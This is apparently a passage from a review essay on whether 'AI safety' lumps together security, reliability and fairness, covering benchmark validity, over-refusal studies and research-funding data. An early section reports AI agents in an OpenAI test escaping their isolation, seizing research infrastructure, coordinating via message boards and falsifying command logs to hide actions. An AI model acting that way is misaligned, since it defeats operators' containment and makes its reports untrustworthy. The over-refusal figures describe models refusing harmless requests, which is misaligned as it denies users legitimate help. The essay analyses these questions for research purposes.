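| Event | By intent | By direction | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions extract records | Security | Both | Security |
| A poisoner simply asks | Unclear | Safety | Not security |
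| The break-in, for OpenAI | Safety, if only human intent counts | Safety | Security |
| The break-in, for Hugging Face | Safety, if only human intent counts | Security | Security |

The direction of harm works best as a criterion for the break-in, because it explains why the two companies saw the same event differently. But that direction depends on where an engineer draws the boundary of the system. The agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. This was an internal failure if the system is OpenAI as a whole, but if the system is the model, the infrastructure was part of the environment that needed protection from the model.

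The incident also supports Bloomfield and colleagues. OpenAI's test was unsafe for outsiders partly because its isolation was insecure. An imaginary calculation shows why engineers can't treat agents like these as a source of random faults. Suppose an agent has a million possible actions, exactly one of which would let it out. An agent that tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of escaping. For 1,000 such agents working separately, the chance that at least one escapes is

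$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

If agents share notes and never repeat an attempt, one of them is certain to escape. Agents that can work out where weaknesses are likely to be will need far fewer attempts. OpenAI had tested its isolation before the incident, but the agents found and combined weaknesses nobody had known about.

The evidence may also be unreliable because the agents could falsify it, a problem engineers don't normally face when they test a brake. The agents developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small trials of it. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents to analyse it, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't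 rule them out.

Even in the example of Alice and Bob, reliability and security were harder to separate than they first appeared. One agent on the message board accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody wanted. After this mistake, agents began signing some messages cryptographically, which is the sort of defence Alice needs against Eve.

### Which distinctions hold

The distinctions between *losses* remain clear. Hugging Face could report which data and credentials the intruders had reached before it knew who they were or what they wanted. The hospital can tell a leaked record from a wrong dose, and a wrong dose from a death. Fairness needs its own measure because the older attributes don't cover it, but an engineer can still measure it separately.

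Sorting by *cause* works less well. Intent is still a useful criterion when the attacker is a person, because engineers then know to expect the attacker to adapt, but it fails when a model adapts in the same way without anyone intending it to. Misuse also needs its own category, because a model can do serious harm while delivering correct service to someone with a bad purpose.

The agents' earlier behaviour at OpenAI suggests that the difference matters in practice. In late May a team there saw an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that was. They removed exposed credentials, blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges and rebuilt the affected software, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had built a new board. The repairs had fixed particular vulnerabilities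 but hadn't changed the agents' tendency to look for more. OpenAI later estimated that its monitoring of models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Better training alone wouldn't be enough either, because a human attacker could still have found the weaknesses in Hugging Face's software even if OpenAI's agents had stayed within their task.

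## Whether the grouping has distorted evaluation

An engineer who can tell a leaked record from a wrong dose can also measure the two separately. In practice, developers often report results on safety benchmarks, fixed sets of test inputs with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Critics complain that many of these benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capability, that people read a model's score as if it described the whole system around the model, and that a score combining several properties can obscure a weakness in one of them.

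### Safety tests that track capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated the complaint about capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They put the results in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. With those weights $w_j$, the capability score of model $i$ is

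$$c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j.$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Next they ranked the same models by their results on a safety test, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

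$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 for safety, the correlation is 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test whose correlation with capability is above that level tracks capability at least as closely as the capability tests track each other on average. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

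| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Material for research on scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Coping with deliberately tricky sentences | ANLI | 81.5% |
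| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Avoiding bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in a text game | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

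Tests on the same subject could give opposite results. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Tests using tricky sentences that had fooled earlier models now mostly measured capability, while jailbreak tests did not. Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast in image recognition. Performance on naturally confusing photographs correlated almost perfectly with ordinary accuracy (97.9%), while performance against calculated attacks correlated negatively with it (−41.8%).

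For calibration, the result depended on the formula. Researchers often use the Brier score, on which lower is better. If $c$ is a model's confidence in an answer and $p_c$ is the share of answers at that confidence that turn out to be right, the score for right-or-wrong answers is

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_c-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big].$$

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and the second model's score is worse only because it is less accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

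Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks inadvertently measure general capability, but that fraction depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA, for instance, is a very hard science exam created in the hope that it would help research on supervising advanced AI. Like any exam, it can be expected to measure knowledge.

A correlation across models could also arise because companies that can afford a larger model can usually afford more safety training. Model size and safety scores could then rise together even if the test measured safety well. For TruthfulQA, there is some evidence against this explanation. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, and still found a correlation of 69.7%.

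### Properties that improve with capability

One objection is that a property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. Pedestrian detection, for example, improves as a car's vision model becomes more accurate, and a car that detects pedestrians better will probably hit fewer of them.

Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They say that if a real safety property closely follows capability, it will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. That is advice about how to spend research effort, but a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how often each one gives a wrong dose. It doesn't matter to the patients whether the better chatbot came from safety research or is just a larger model.

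A high correlation therefore weakens a developer's claim to have done extra work on safety, but the test can still be useful to a buyer. Ren and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn against treating such a test as a measure of overall risk. The more capable models in their sample repeated fewer misconceptions, but they also contained more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

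### Later tests on agents

The models tested in *Safetywashing* are now old, and much of the later work is about agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two knowledge tests. One was GPQA, which *Safetywashing* had counted as a safety benchmark.

The benchmark results showed no consistent link between capability and safety. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. More capable models did better when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records (a 71% correlation with one of the knowledge tests), but hardly better when it counted only how many safe records they recognised (16%). In fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail someone or leak information,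 more capable models behaved somewhat worse (−44%). This correlation weakened to −16% when Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, and the uncertainty around both figures was large.

The models' safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. But it was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge and the second worst at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material it was reading. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in any of the benchmarks, since each tests different behaviour, but it means a developer can't substitute one for another.

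AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it is incompetent. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, designed a test to separate safety from incompetence. They collected 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 phone apps and asked eight agents what they would do next. In one case, a user has asked for a song and the screen shows a paid subscription. A safe agent stops and asks the user, and an unsafe one subscribes. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant does no harm, but it hasn't made a safe choice either.

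| Agent | Success at ordinary phone tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% |

AutoGLM would score as slightly safer than Gemini on a test that counted only unsafe actions, although Gemini chose the safe action more than three times as often. Claude and MobileAgent were almost equally good at ordinary tasks, but MobileAgent took the unsafe action more than four times as often, so capability doesn't determine safety here.

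The complaint about capability is therefore right about many tests in use in 2024, but not about safety testing in general. Some agent tests have the opposite fault, giving a weak model credit for avoiding harm it was unable to do. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 40 agent benchmarks measured only safety. Unless evaluators also measure how well an agent does its job, they may not notice that it is harmless because it can't do much.

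### Model scores and safety in use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that testing a model can't settle whether it is safe. They were writing mainly about misuse. A phishing email, for example, may contain only a note about an urgent deadline and a link. The email itself is ordinary, and the danger is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

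They make a similar argument about disinformation. A propagandist could ask a model that never writes anything false to summarise real news stories, then add misleading context. They cite research on social media that found true but misleading material had increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material had. They would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

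Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model never to produce them. They also think studying models is a sensible way to understand the harm to people who rely on bad legal or medical advice. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to blanket statements and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system. Since Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse was not useless, the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

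Benchmarks rarely give anyone a way to get from a model's score to harm in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that:

- 81% tested only for risks that their authors had defined in advance
- 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates
- 68% used isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply
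- 17% distinguished between more and less severe harm

One suggested partial remedy is to multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how common that request is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. These rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points, but hateful requests are nearly three times as common, so the model would answer about 69 of them in every million queries, compared with about 11 requests about self-harm. This still estimates how often the model answers, not how often people get hurt, and it assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the test.

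Driverless taxis provide an example of measuring harm in use. Waymo calculated that over 271 million miles, its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, or 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

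A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The comparison is imperfect because data on human drivers' crashes is easy to get, but the same data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through (Hughes, *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

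These figures cover everything that affects whether a Waymo car crashes, including its sensors, its maps and how other drivers react to it. A test of the vision model on stored images would cover only one component. Evaluators can also divide crashes by who was involved. Koopman and Widen had imagined driverless cars that reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was instead greater for pedestrians and cyclists.

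A crash rate leaves out some harm, such as the delay when a stationary robotaxi blocks a fire engine. It is also a poor measure of very rare failures, and nobody can measure it until the company puts cars on the road. For dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, developers have to test the model before any harm occurs. The model is only one component of a system, but the test result is still useful evidence if nobody mistakes it for a result on the whole system.

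It is less clear how often people make that mistake. Yu and colleagues warn that good results can create a false sense of security, but they reviewed the benchmarks, not the decisions companies and regulators based on them. Only 34% of the benchmarks listed the risks they left out, so readers would often have had to work out the limits themselves.

### Combined scores and over-refusal

Once companies made refusal part of what they meant by safety, they needed to know when a model was refusing too much. Over-refusal means turning down a request the model could safely answer, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for.

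In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models refuse harmless requests. They had one model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded dangerous. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless, which left 80,000 prompts. Claude 2.1, from 2023, refused 73% of them, and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%, though newer models usually refused fewer. On a harder set of about 1,000 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 89% between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Most of the 32 models they tested had become safer partly by becoming more cautious in general.

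Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−3%) between over-refusal and helping with harmful requests across 21 publicly downloadable models. The table gives the results for four of these models on prompts from OR-Bench.

| Model | Refused a harmless request | Gave a harmful answer to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
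| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

The two studies tested different models, so this doesn't prove that the trade-off disappeared between 2024 and 2026. The later one included smaller regional models such as Airavata, from India, which did badly on both measures. But Qwen did well on both, so a developer doesn't always have to accept one problem to avoid the other. The figures for over-refusal are more trustworthy than those for harmful answers, because Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and the judges' results agreed much more closely on over-refusal.

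Llama and DeepSeek have opposite weaknesses, and an average could hide them. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones. Both average 84%. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, they will make very different mistakes in a million requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 20 | 300 |
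| Harmless requests refused | 299,700 | 19,980 |

Model B answers 280 more harmful requests than model A, which refuses 279,720 more harmless ones. Model A is better only if answering a harmful request is more than 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The models look equivalent at an average of 84% because the average gives the two error rates equal weight.

Researchers do publish combined scores like this. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports how often models refuse harmful and harmless requests, then merges the two into an F1 score. F1 combines precision $P$, here the share of refusals that were justified, with recall $R$, the share of harmful requests that the model refused:

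$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A model can get a respectable F1 score without telling safe from unsafe at all. R-Judge also uses F1, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. If a model labels every record "unsafe", its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this strategy would beat five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

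Overall rates can also hide unfair treatment of particular groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and a related model refused to respond to someone who had written that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the worst result for any group and model in the study. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that over-refusal benchmarks usually score each prompt separately, so they don't show whether a model that answers a question would refuse the same question in slightly different words.

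### Reliability in separate dimensions

Narayanan and Kapoor later helped to build an alternative to single scores. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields to divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with faults, changes in its tools and reworded instructions.
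- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how bad the consequences could be.

They measured these with 12 metrics, most of which try to remove the effect of overall accuracy. For consistency of outcome, they have the agent attempt each of $T$ tasks five times, and if $\hat p_t$ is its success rate on task $t$, the score is

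$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, while another succeeds three times out of five on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.04. A company could give the first agent the six tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, but it couldn't fully rely on the second for any task.

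Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Calibration got noticeably better, and recent models broke fewer rules. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models recovered well when a tool failed, but some did much worse when a user reworded the request.

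The study covers only two benchmarks. Others had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. They also relied on a language model to judge rule violations. Still, the results show why evaluators shouldn't infer reliability from accuracy.

They left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can make a rare disaster look unimportant. Their separate safety score is

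$$1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}],$$

where severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a major one. Even this formula can hide a difference. An agent that causes a major violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues avoid the problem by also reporting frequency and severity separately, so that a buyer can tell which agent occasionally deletes a database.

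### The word or the measurement

The claim that combined scores hide trade-offs has the strongest support, because it follows from arithmetic and researchers have found real models with opposite weaknesses. The shared word "safety" has contributed to some of these problems. The benchmark BBQ, for example, uses ambiguous questions to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Another version of the questions supplies the missing information, which makes it a reading test, and it has a 76.8% correlation with capability. The BBQ paper presented that version only as a contrast, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used it as a safety metric. They suggest that companies want to look responsible, that researchers want grants for safety work, and that people tend to assume anything a safety team publishes is about safety. The vagueness of the word makes it easier to act on these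 motives and to make this assumption.

The word "safety" may also encourage evaluators to combine results that should be kept separate. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, includes requests for copyright infringement alongside much more dangerous ones, and reports a single attack success rate for all of them. Yu and colleagues say the single rate hides differences in the kind of risk.

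But many of the faults would remain if everyone stopped using the word "safety". TruthfulQA and the Brier score have specific purposes, and both still correlated with accuracy when researchers compared models. A model that called every record unsafe would get the same F1 score on R-Judge if the benchmark were called a test of hazard recognition. Tests that have nothing to do with safety have similar problems. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a review in which Bean and colleagues examined 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds and recommended eight changes to make them more valid.

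Properties grouped under one term can still be measured separately. Avižienis and colleagues put five attributes under "dependability" and defined each one separately. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as part of reliability, whereas AI researchers usually treat reliability as part of safety, but they still report safety on its own. Poor measurement therefore seems to be the main cause of the faults in these benchmarks. The word "safety" causes more problems afterwards, when a company publishes the result and readers have to guess which kind of safety it tested.

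## Whether the grouping has distorted research priorities

The word "safety" could also affect which problems researchers choose to work on. Critics who say it has distorted research need a standard for what researchers should have studied, and evidence that grouping so many concerns under one word changed what they studied.

People don't agree on a standard for judging whether research priorities have been distorted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rank projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, while others would put preventing catastrophe first. Someone who fears extinction could therefore see a surge of papers on loss of control as a correction, while someone who studies biased hiring could see it as a distortion.

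A topic's falling share of papers doesn't prove that other research has crowded it out. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year on bias and 10 on loss of control, and five years later they publish 200 and 400. Bias has fallen from 91% of the total to 33%, although the number of papers on it has doubled. Loss of control has crowded out bias only if researchers would otherwise have written more than 200 papers on bias, which paper counts can't show.

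Some critics say research on catastrophic risk crowds out research on present harms. Others say work on present harms and on rules about what chatbots may say crowds out research on catastrophic risk. Still others say both crowd out ordinary engineering.

### Which papers count as safety research

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following references from 11 influential papers, and ended the search in November 2023. From 2,783 candidates they kept 383 and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents resisting correction, and included a few papers on existential risk. The most common kind of paper developed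 an algorithm and tested it on data, while about 10% offered theoretical algorithms with proofs.

They conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction and that it continues older safety engineering. The first conclusion is reasonable for peer-reviewed papers, although a search for "robust" was bound to find a lot of work on robustness. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where researchers often discuss existential risk. The second conclusion blurs the older distinction between reliability and safety, since a reliable system can still be unsafe. Coping with noisy data is mainly a matter of reliability, as their own comparison with "reliability engineering" suggests.

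Silva and Oduro used a narrower definition of safety that covered only work on highly capable systems, and they put general reliability in a separate class. Of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety, 72% were about interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming or alignment training. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling models that might resist.

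A finding that safety research neglects some subject may only reflect how the researchers defined safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had classified many of the same papers as Silva and Oduro, using a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers they called safety, Silva and Oduro's first screening put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, which suggests that "safety" is a less stable label than "ethics".

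### Catastrophic risk and present harms

The first complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that concern about unlikely but enormous dangers takes talent, money and attention away from harms that already affect people, especially marginalised groups.

Paper counts give limited support to the claim that the grouping has distorted research priorities. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 (4.6%) to 1,213 (6.0%). The share of ethics papers appearing at the three specialist venues fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, so ethics researchers weren't retreating to their own conferences. But at the general machine learning and language conferences, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, well behind safety.

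*Whose fairness?* (2026) offers better evidence of crowding out. In its collection of 692 papers on AI bias, the number published each year rose from 53 in 2021 to 145 in 2023, then almost stopped growing, with 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The slowdown coincides with the surge in safety papers, but it doesn't fit Silva and Oduro's data, in which ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of a total that nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025. The number of ethics papers must therefore have grown by about half or more, and about 40% of them were still about fairness. The slowdown may have more to do with how the 692 papers were collected.

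Distortion is more plausible at companies. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

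Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects that matter once people are using a model. These are some of the results, with papers by several institutions divided among them:

| Subject | Companies (1,527 papers) | Universities (3,578 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
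| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| All eight subjects | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) |

Both groups published little on these subjects. The companies published at a lower rate than the universities, but matching the universities' rate would have added only about 26 papers in five years. The search probably missed some work, because it used medical keywords such as "hospital" and "clinician", which a paper on diagnosing cancer might not contain. It also left out anything the companies learned from monitoring their products and kept private.

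### Who pays, and who works with whom

Donors put a lot of money into work on catastrophic risk. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each of 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Manifund runs a platform for charitable grants and is one of the 13. The table shows five of the others.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
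| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber threats, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly existential risk |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research |

The 13 entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient allocated its $1 billion to catastrophic risks generally. Its public lists showed only about $287 million in grants for 2026 so far, though they left out at least one grant of $160 million.

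Even if these totals are roughly right, they don't show that fairness research lost money. Manifund doesn't count spending on fairness, so there is no fairness total to compare them with. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports, so if Coefficient gave less to AI safety, the money might go to malaria prevention rather than to studies of biased hiring. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in young people suggests that a broad idea of safety can also bring money to work on present harms.

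Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped the connections among 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If $n_{SS}$ is the number of links between two safety authors, $n_{EE}$ between two ethics authors, and $n_{SE}$ between one of each, that share is

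$$h=\frac{n_{SS}+n_{EE}}{n_{SS}+n_{EE}+n_{SE}}.$$

They also report shares of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them, which gives exactly 83.1%. The calculation therefore seems to have no separate category for authors who worked on both subjects, although they made up 51% of the network. The camps are still real, since pairing the remaining authors at random would put only about half of the links within a camp. But describing the network as two isolated communities leaves out the half of its authors who worked on both subjects.

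The study's other main finding is weaker than it looks. Roytburg and Miller infer that the connection between the camps is fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few authors having many co-authors. They also didn't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of specialities, such as computer vision and learning theory, which might be just as separate.

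Ethics and safety research may be converging in subject matter, even if the researchers remain divided. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of AI laboratories. They used a language model to measure how similar the titles and abstracts were in meaning. The two sets became more alike over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence.

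### Whether catastrophic risk lost out instead

People who put catastrophe first can point to Silva and Oduro's 28 papers and to a change in what safety researchers do. In 2020, 56% of safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025 that share had fallen to 33%, while the share about attacking, defending, testing or constraining models had risen from 18% to 60%. Much of the newer work concerns jailbreaks and safeguards for chatbots. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed agents behave, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%.

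The theory went from about six papers in 2020 to eight in 2025, so that last figure reflects growth in the research around it. It does not show that researchers left the theory for chatbot work.

The count of 28 also understates the effort. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main subject, based only on its title and abstract. They counted 761 papers on interpretability and 113 on scalable oversight separately, although researchers often hope this work will help them control more powerful systems. Their sample also left out workshops, preprints and company reports.

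Much of the work on existential risk appears in those other places. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community behind this work formed and maintained itself. They examined the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path in which a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In 2022, grants from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund strengthened the community, which kept going after his exchange went bankrupt and the fund closed.

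According to a summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found a close-knit group that relied heavily on trust and reputation and had an outsized influence on policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. A community with its own forums, donors and career advisers is hard to describe as crowded out, even if it publishes few papers at the main conferences. Governments also fund some of its subjects. Britain's AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which had £27 million in total from governments, companies and philanthropists.

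### Ordinary engineering

Work on making models reliable seems to be thriving. It was the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review. At a workshop on trustworthy language processing, papers on truthfulness rose from none in 2021 and 2022 to 13 or 14 a year in 2025 and 2026, according to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026). The workshop's papers on fairness stayed at six or seven a year from 2023, while those on ethics and safety rose from three to nine. The workshop is small, but its paper counts show no sign that one subject grew at the expense of another.

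Research on whole systems in use is much rarer. Silva and Oduro found that 0.8% of safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers, and that 0.4% drew on audits, compared with 4.9%. Moderation and filtering are examples of the external checks that Bloomfield and Rushby want around a model, but Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on them in their database.

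A safety engineer could fairly call this a serious gap. But "crowding out" implies that machine learning researchers used to work on system safety, and they probably never did much of it. Kurd and Kelly were already complaining in 2003 that neural network researchers offered better generalisation in place of safety arguments. Safety engineers also publish at their own conferences, which these studies mostly didn't cover.

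### Other explanations for the priorities

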